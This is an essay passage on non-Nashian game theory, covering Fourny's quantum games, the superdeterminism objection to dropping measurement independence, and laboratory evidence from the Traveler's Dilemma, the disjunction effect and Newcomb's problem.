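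John Bell's 1964 theorem shows the role of the premise. Two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, each receive one particle from an entangled pair. Each chooses between two measurements, each with two possible results. Suppose the particles carry instructions that fix the result of every measurement, and nothing passes between the two sites faster than light.

No set of instructions can make Alice's and Bob's results match for three of the four combinations of measurements and differ for the fourth, because if the results match for the first three, they must also match for the fourth. Particles that follow such instructions can therefore fit this pattern at most 75% of the time on average. This limit is a Bell inequality. Quantum theory predicts about 85% for suitable measurements, and experiments agree with that prediction.

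The 75% limit depends on *measurement independence*, the assumption that the particles' instructions don't vary with the measurements Alice and Bob choose. Alice and Bob can test each pair of particles with only one of the four combinations. Suppose every set of instructions fails for exactly one combination. If the choice of measurements is independent of the instructions, a quarter of the pairs will be tested with the combination for which they fail. If only 15% are, the particles reach quantum theory's 85% without any influence between the two sites. *Extending Bell's Theorem* (2026) makes the general point that Bell inequalities can fail if the hidden instructions are distributed differently in runs with different measurements.

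Experiments therefore force physicists to give up at least one assumption. Fourny (2024) writes in *Spacetime games subsume causal contextuality scenarios* that most of the literature keeps measurement independence and gives up locality, the principle that no influence travels faster than light. Fourny wants to keep locality and give up measurement independence instead.

### Experiments as games against nature

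In *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics*, Michal Baczyk and Fourny turn Bell's experiment into a game with four players. Alice and Bob choose the measurements, while Carol and David represent nature at the two sites and choose the results. Carol knows which measurement Alice chose but not which one Bob chose, and David knows Bob's choice but not Alice's. Each of the four combinations of measurements has four possible combinations of results, so the game has 16 outcomes.

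Physicists often describe nature as minimising some quantity. Light, for example, takes the quickest path between two points. Baczyk and Fourny propose deriving nature's payoffs from a principle of this kind, the principle of least action, but they don't say which action nature minimises. They solve the game with arbitrary payoffs to demonstrate the method, so the results don't describe real particles. The Nash equilibrium they find gives the four players 10, 15, 10 and 3, and the PTE gives them 14, 16, 11 and 12.

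Their argument against Nash matches each assumption behind the Bell inequalities to a feature of standard game theory:

| Assumption in physics | Counterpart in the game |
|---|---|
| Locality | Players know only what is in their past light cone |
| Realism (every possible measurement has a definite result) | A strategy specifies a choice at every information set, including those the game doesn't reach |
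| Measurement independence | Each player considers changing strategy while the others' strategies stay the same |

A game with all three features has to obey the Bell inequalities, which experiments violate. Baczyk and Fourny conclude that a game-theoretic account of quantum physics must drop the third feature. The PTE also lacks the second, because it leaves Carol's choice undefined for the measurement that Alice didn't make. Baczyk and Fourny count this as an advantage, since the Kochen-Specker theorem rules out assigning fixed results to all measurements regardless of which others accompany them. They admit that one could keep Nash's framework by letting every player choose at random, but then no player would be making rational decisions.

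Fourny later described this argument as qualitative and made it more exact. Suppose that nature uses a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among complete plans λ, each specifying a result for every measurement. If Alice and Bob choose measurements a and b independently of that plan, the probability of results x and y is

P(x, y given a, b) = sum over λ of P(λ) × P(x given a, λ) × P(y given b, λ)

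This is the formula from which physicists derive the Bell inequalities, so independent mixed strategies can't reproduce the quantum results.

However, the formula depends on measurement independence, which is a statistical assumption about the players' choices, while Nash's test concerns what would happen if one player alone changed strategy. In *Contingent free choice*, Fourny argues that statistical independence implies counterfactual independence, but the case against Nash needs the converse, which Aumann's correlated equilibrium shows to be false. If Alice, Bob and nature all act on linked signals, nature's plan can be correlated with the measurements, so the results can violate the Bell inequalities. Each player still considers changing only their own strategy, which is why Fourny himself classifies correlated equilibrium as Nashian. If every player is indifferent between all the outcomes,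 any set of linked signals gives such an equilibrium. The experiments therefore conflict with local models in which the players randomise independently, but not with Nash's assumption about deviations.

### Learning nature's payoffs

To make predictions about real experiments, the theory needs specific payoffs for nature. As a student at ETH Zürich, Pauschitz (2023) wrote software that converts a description of a quantum experiment into a game with hidden moves, but left checking its consistency with quantum theory for later work. *Extending quantum theory with AI-assisted deterministic game theory* (Pauschitz, Moseley and Fourny, 2026) reports a first attempt to find the payoffs by machine learning.

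Their model uses a neural network to assign each player a payoff at every outcome. The payoffs also depend on a hidden variable, which the program draws at random for each run. The PTE then determines both the measurements and the results. The program simulates many runs, counts how often each pair of results occurs for each pair of measurements, and compares these frequencies with the predictions of quantum theory. It then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This adjustment would be difficult with an exact PTE procedure, because a small change in payoffs can leave the outcome unchanged or suddenly switch it, so the team used a smoothed version during training.

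Pauschitz and colleagues tested the method on Bell's experiment with measurement angles 45 degrees apart. The simulated frequencies violated the Bell inequality and came close to the quantum predictions. They attribute the difference to the finite number of runs and the limited training time.

The result shows that the PTE can be made to fit this experiment, but it is weak evidence that nature works this way. The team trained the model on the quantum predictions it was meant to reproduce, with a payoff formula based heavily on Bell's original paper. They also reduced the experiment to a single variable, the angle between the measurements. And a model without measurement independence can easily violate a Bell inequality. *Bounding Freedom of Choice via Causal Network Embeddings* (2026) notes that even small departures from independence can reproduce every correlation available from maximally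 entangled particles. Larger departures can produce stronger correlations than quantum theory allows.

The team describes its work as a framework for predicting individual runs, but so far it has compared only frequencies. Predicting a run in a laboratory would require knowing the hidden variable, which the program draws at random. In 2019, Fourny had pointed out that a version of the theory with definite payoffs would predict which measurements people choose as well as what they find, and so could be proved wrong. He suggested starting with experiments in which the result of one measurement determines the choice of the next, so that no human choice is involved. The 2026 paper doesn't report such a test and describes its model as a toy and a proof of concept.

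### The superdeterminism objection

Physicists usually call a theory *superdeterministic* if it avoids Bell's conclusion by letting the hidden variables and the choice of measurements depend on each other. The standard objection is that such a theory would undermine experiments in general. Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser pointed out in 1976 that one can always suppose a hidden factor controlled choices that look random. If scientists took such suspicions seriously, they could dismiss any experimental result.

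*The Burden of Fundamentality* (Cafiero, Molinari and Hance, 2026) recounts the philosopher Tim Maudlin's version, in which a defender of the tobacco industry says that a common cause makes people both smoke and get cancer. Researchers then expose randomly chosen animals to smoke, and those animals get cancer. The defender replies that the random selection must somehow have favoured animals already prone to cancer. Baas and Le Bihan add, in *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?* (2020), that without statistical independence scientists couldn't treat repeated runs of an experiment as comparable.

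Fourny replies in *Contingent free choice* that his proposal differs from superdeterminism, which he describes as having no free choice at all. In his proposal, experimenters could have chosen differently. In 2024, he also replied that measurement independence is a mathematical assumption that may be false, and that a deeper theory could remain undiscovered if nobody studies the alternative.

The first reply addresses freedom rather than the objection, which is about evidence. A drug trial is unreliable if the patients who get the drug were already healthier, whether or not the doctor could have assigned them differently. The reply is also disputed as a point about freedom. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, argue that an experimenter in a superdeterministic world often couldn't have made a different measurement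 *on the same particles*, and that some compatibilist accounts count this as a loss of freedom. Fourny's theory seems to have the same consequence, since a different choice would have come with a different past.

His second reply is a good reason to allow the research, but it doesn't explain why drug trials would still work. Sabine Hossenfelder answers more directly in *Superdeterminism* (2020). She argues that scientists assume statistical independence for everyday objects because the assumption works, which doesn't show that it holds for quantum particles. She agrees that merely denying independence explains nothing, since the denial could fit any data, and says that a superdeterministic theory has to do more.

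To use this answer, Fourny would need to explain why the dependence is confined to experiments like Bell's. In *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* (2020), Eddy Keming Chen grants that such a limit is consistent but doubts that known physics supplies one. The limit can't simply separate reliable random devices from unreliable ones because, as Waegell and McQueen observe, the same coin tosses could assign patients in a drug trial and choose the measurements in a Bell experiment. Under a superdeterministic theory, those tosses would have to produce a representative sample of patients but not of particles. Waegell and McQueen consider superdeterminism "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific. That also seems a fair description of the quantum games until someone derives nature's payoffs from a principle that covers coins and patients too.

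### From particles to people

If the programme succeeded and physicists found payoffs for nature that predict individual measurements, it would be a major discovery, but it would do little to settle whether to take one box. A two-boxer could treat the particles as she treats the opaque box, by accepting that the hidden variables are correlated with the measurements but denying that the variables would have been different if she had made another measurement. The correlation might come from a common cause in the distant past, which she would hold fixed when considering another measurement.

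The answer to the superdeterminism objection also makes it harder to apply the physics to people. If the dependence is confined to entangled particles, it gives two suspects in separate rooms no reason to think their choices are linked. If it extends to people's choices in general, it might support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it would also cast doubt on randomised trials.

The theory of rational choice doesn't depend on the success of the physics either. People can predict one another because they share a way of reasoning or know each other well, and neither requires a violation of measurement independence in quantum experiments. The PTE could also be useful in physics even if particles have no preferences. Nature's "payoffs" would be quantities in an equation, and the elimination procedure would be a way of solving it. If that worked, it wouldn't show that people ought to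 reason by the PTE.

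## Comparing the predictions with how people play

Supporters of non-Nashian reasoning also use it to describe how some people behave. Fourny says that some people act as the PTE predicts, for instance by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. His model of honest people, who believe that others foresee their choices, could also apply to keeping promises, since such a person assumes that nobody would have trusted her if she were going to break her word. Fourny also applies the model to young children, who lie badly because they think everyone knows what they know. The model fits children less well, because a child can think her mother knows about the missing biscuit without thinking her mother would also have foreseen any other choice.

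Fourny also proposes the theory as a guide to what people *should* do. Experiments can test whether the theory describes how people play, but they can't settle whether people should follow it. People who cooperate may be making a mistake, and the PTE could be good advice even if nobody follows it.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994. An airline loses identical antiques belonging to two travellers and asks each of them separately to claim a value. Both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the airline adds a reward R to the lower claimant's payment and deducts R from the other's.

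Suppose claims can range from 180 to 300 cents and R is 5. If both travellers claim 300, each gets 300, but if only one drops to 299, that traveller gets 304. The other would then do better with 298, and so on down to 180. Both claiming 180 is the only Nash equilibrium for any R above 1.

The PTE is the highest claim, 300. Fourny derives this for a small version with three possible claims, and the same procedure works here. Claiming 180 guarantees 180, which eliminates every outcome that gives either traveller less. This threshold then rises by R each round until it reaches 300, which takes 25 rounds if R is 5 and two if R is 180. R affects how some outcomes rank, but travellers who make the same claim never pay the penalty, so the best outcome with matching claims is always 300 each.

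In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt had 50 economics students at the University of Virginia play this game for cash. Each student played once with R at 5 cents and once with R at 180 cents, with other games in between, and the order of the two versions alternated between sessions.

| | R = 5 | R = 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 180 | 180 |
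| PTE | 300 | 300 |
| Average claim | 280 | 201 |
| Most common choice | About 80% made the highest claim | About 80% made the lowest claim |

Each theory fits only one column. A fixed mixture of Nashian and non-Nashian players can't explain this, because the same people played both versions. If about 80% chose 300 in one version and about 80% chose 180 in the other, then at least about 60% made both choices.

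Practice doesn't remove the effect either. Goeree and Holt report a 1999 experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues, in which people played repeatedly with changing partners and could claim between 80 and 200. In the last three rounds, claims averaged 195 with a penalty of 5, 186 with 10, 119 with 20, 138 with 25, 85 with 50 and 81 with 80.

### Small mistakes and small chances of detection

Players can have reason to make high claims without non-Nashian reasoning. Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* explains that the full game has no dominant choice. In the article's version, claims run from 2 to 100, and a player whose opponent claims 4 or more does best by claiming more than 2. Someone who expects a high claim therefore has a reason to make one too, even if she treats the other player's claim as fixed.

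A player should still undercut the other's claim slightly, but failing to do so may cost her little. Against a claim of 300 cents, choosing 300 instead of 299 costs her 4 cents if the penalty R is 5 cents and 179 cents if R is 180. Goeree and Holt expected people to err towards high claims more often when R was small. A model in which people make a mistake less often the more it costs them, and expect the same of others, came close to the distribution of claims late in Capra's experiment. The PTE cannot take the size of these losses into account.

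Translucency does. In Capraro and Halpern's model, a player who intends to make the highest claim thinks the other might detect a switch and respond with the lowest. Applied to Goeree and Holt's game, the model justifies claiming 300 with a penalty of 5 if she puts the chance of detection at about 3% or more and the chance that the other claims 300 at about 4% or more. With a penalty of 180, she must be at least 60% sure that the other will claim 300 even if detection is certain, and 86% sure if detection has an even chance. (These figures follow from the inequality in Capraro and Halpern's proof. The bound they print for detection chances below one half is wrong, and would justify claiming 300 with no chance of detection at all.)

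So both translucency and noisy choice predict that claims fall as the penalty rises. Separating them requires other games.

### Six regularities

Capraro and Halpern list six regularities from experiments on games in which everyone gains if all cooperate:

| Game | Cooperation is more common when |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The benefit is larger relative to the cost |
| Traveler's Dilemma | The penalty is smaller |
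| Public goods game | Each contributed dollar pays everyone more |
| Public goods game | The group is larger |
| Price competition | There are fewer firms |
| Price competition | The lowest permitted price is lower |

Translucency predicts all six if the population includes people with a wide range of beliefs about detection and about how often others cooperate. The PTE predicts none of them, because it recommends full cooperation in all four games whatever these quantities are.

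Noisy choice explains play in the prisoner's dilemma less well than in the Traveler's Dilemma. In the standard model, people choose an option more often the more it pays. Defecting always pays more than cooperating, so the model can't produce a cooperation rate above 50%. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment in which the rate was close to 80% when the benefit of cooperation was ten times its cost.

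Social preferences are a more serious rival explanation. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, in which people dislike inequality, makes no clear prediction about the effect of group size in the public goods game. But Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's model, in which people care about the total payoff and the lowest payoff as well as their own, predicts all six regularities.

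Capraro and Halpern distinguish their model from Charness and Rabin's by citing an experiment in which a person could either gain a sum at a stranger's expense or lose the same sum to the stranger. Charness and Rabin's model predicts that nobody would give the money away, but a quarter of the participants did. Capraro and Halpern say that the givers may have thought their friends would find out and approve. This is a very loose use of the idea of translucency, because the stranger makes no choice that could depend on the giver's, and wanting one's friends' approval is an ordinary causal motive.

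Laboratory players usually meet anonymously through computers, so they have no obvious reason to think anyone can detect their plans. Capraro and Halpern support their appeal to everyday habits with studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people give more and litter less. Those studies suggest that feeling observed changes behaviour, but someone who litters has no opponent who might respond. In 2014 Capraro and Halpern still wanted experiments to test whether players believe they are translucent, and how strongly.

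### Cooperating only in ignorance

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found a pattern that social preferences explain less easily. In experiments for their 1992 paper, *Thinking through uncertainty*, people played a series of one-round prisoner's dilemmas against different opponents. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* reports that participants who won a place in a "bonus group" saw the opponent's choice before making their own. About 90% defected when they knew the other's choice, compared with 63% when they didn't. *Eristic reasoning* says the 63% figure comes from 444 participants, but 444 is probably the number of decisions, since each person played many games.

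The pattern violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. If a player would defect if she learned that the other player had cooperated, and would also defect if she learned that he had defected, she should defect when she doesn't know which he did. This holds even if she cares about his payoff, as long as she treats his choice as fixed. Charness and Rabin's model therefore can't produce the pattern in a single person. Noisy choice can't either, unless people make more mistakes when they are uncertain about what the other player did.

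Theories in which the other player's choice depends on one's own can predict that people cooperate when they don't know the other's choice and defect when they do. Capraro and Halpern say that once a player knows what the other did, he can no longer detect what she intends to do, so she defects. EDT also recommends defecting, because her choice is no longer evidence about his. Shafir and Tversky wrote of "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though their reasoning influenced others while knowing that it has no causal effect.

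The PPE fits the results badly, because it has an informed second player cooperate even with a defector, which few informed players in the experiment would have done. (The comparison is only rough, because the opponents presumably didn't expect anyone to see their choices.)

Shafir and Tversky proposed that people facing uncertainty often don't think through each possibility. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* describes another explanation, in which uncertain players pay less attention to differences in their own payoffs and more to differences in the opponent's. Neither explanation requires players to believe that their choices are linked to their opponents'.

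Some later evidence suggests that people fail to think the cases through. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the effect when participants stated their beliefs about what the other player would do, without the experimenter telling them what he had done. Stating a guess doesn't reveal anything to the other player or fix his choice, so translucency gives no reason for guessing to matter. Guessing could matter if it prompts people to consider what they would do in each case. Croson also found the effect in a game that isn't a dilemma.

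In *Foundations for Cooperation in the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Daley and Sadowski give axioms under which players behave as if their expectations of others varied with their own choices. Each player has a parameter for the strength of this "magical thinking", which an observer can work out from behaviour. In a 2016 supplement to a later version, they show that the model is logically distinct from altruism, inequality aversion and reciprocity in prisoner's dilemmas. But the parameter describes only behaviour, so it doesn't reveal whether a player regards her choice as evidence or thinks the other player would have foreseen a different choice.

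### Newcomb's problem in the laboratory

Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 participants a version of Newcomb's problem. According to Neal, one box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing, depending on how a program predicted the participant would choose. The program was supposedly developed at MIT and had analysed the participant's earlier choices in the session. Shafir and Tversky told participants that 92% of those who had taken only the second box found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both. On those figures, taking only the second box was worth 230 points on average and taking both was worth 62.5. In the experiment, 65% of participants took only the second box.

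This wasn't a very good test. The program didn't exist, the stakes were about a dollar, and Neal doubts that participants spent much time deliberating. (Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time, but they had chosen the rule using the same 40 people's answers.)

The result also doesn't favour NNDT over EDT. The program supposedly relied on answers that participants had already given. As with the childhood medical file, NNDT therefore recommends taking one box only if a different final choice would have come with different earlier answers.

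An older experiment more closely resembles the smoking lesion problem. In 1984 George Quattrone and Tversky found that people taking a medical test chose actions that were signs of a strong heart, even though those actions couldn't affect their health. Nobody was predicting their choices, so this looks more like evidential reasoning, or self-deception, than a belief that they were predictable.

Unlike Shafir and Tversky's participants, professional philosophers lean towards taking both boxes. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% favoured taking both and 31.2% favoured taking one, while the rest gave other answers or none. The survey recorded choices but not reasons, so the one-boxers could include followers of EDT, functional decision theory and NNDT. Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker, a two-boxer surprised by the split, who recalled first thinking that the predictor could be about 90% accurate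 simply by predicting that everyone would take both.

There is still little laboratory evidence on Newcomb's problem. Neal argued in August 2026 that experimenters could build his category-based predictor with current technology, but he reports no trial and thinks one is unlikely for practical, ethical and financial reasons.

### What a better experiment would vary

Neal's design would at least remove the need to lie. The categories could depend on characteristics people don't know about themselves, such as brain volume or gene variants. But announcing the program's accuracy may change it. People who hear that the program is right 70% of the time might behave in a way that lowers its accuracy to 65%, so the experimenter would have to adjust the announced figure until it is true.

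An experimenter could distinguish the theories by varying how the prediction works while keeping the announced accuracy the same. The table gives each theory's advice when that accuracy is high enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

| Basis of the prediction | CDT | EDT | NNDT, if earlier traits stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait fixed long ago, which the participant can't identify in herself | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
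| A model of how the participant reasons | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| The choice itself, read before the box is filled | One box | One box | One box |

The last row is a check on understanding, since anyone who takes both boxes there has probably misunderstood or distrusted the instructions. Comparing the first two rows separates EDT from this version of NNDT. If one-boxing were equally common in both, there would be little reason to look beyond evidential reasoning to explain it. But if NNDT's supporters let the trait vary as well, choices in this experiment couldn't distinguish the two theories.

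Experiments should also vary the predictor's accuracy, using payoffs that make EDT's recommendation depend on it. With the usual payoffs, EDT recommends taking one box if the accuracy is above 50.05%, which is true of almost any competent predictor. With $4 in the transparent box and $10 at stake in the opaque one, the threshold is 70%. People who follow EDT would then take both boxes at an accuracy of 60% and one box at 80%, while people who take one box out of habit or confusion would have no particular reason to switch at 70%.

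The experimenter could also ask each participant, before she opens the opaque box, what it would have contained if she had chosen differently. A one-boxer who expects to find the money but says it would have been there anyway isn't using NNDT's counterfactuals, even though she made the choice NNDT recommends.
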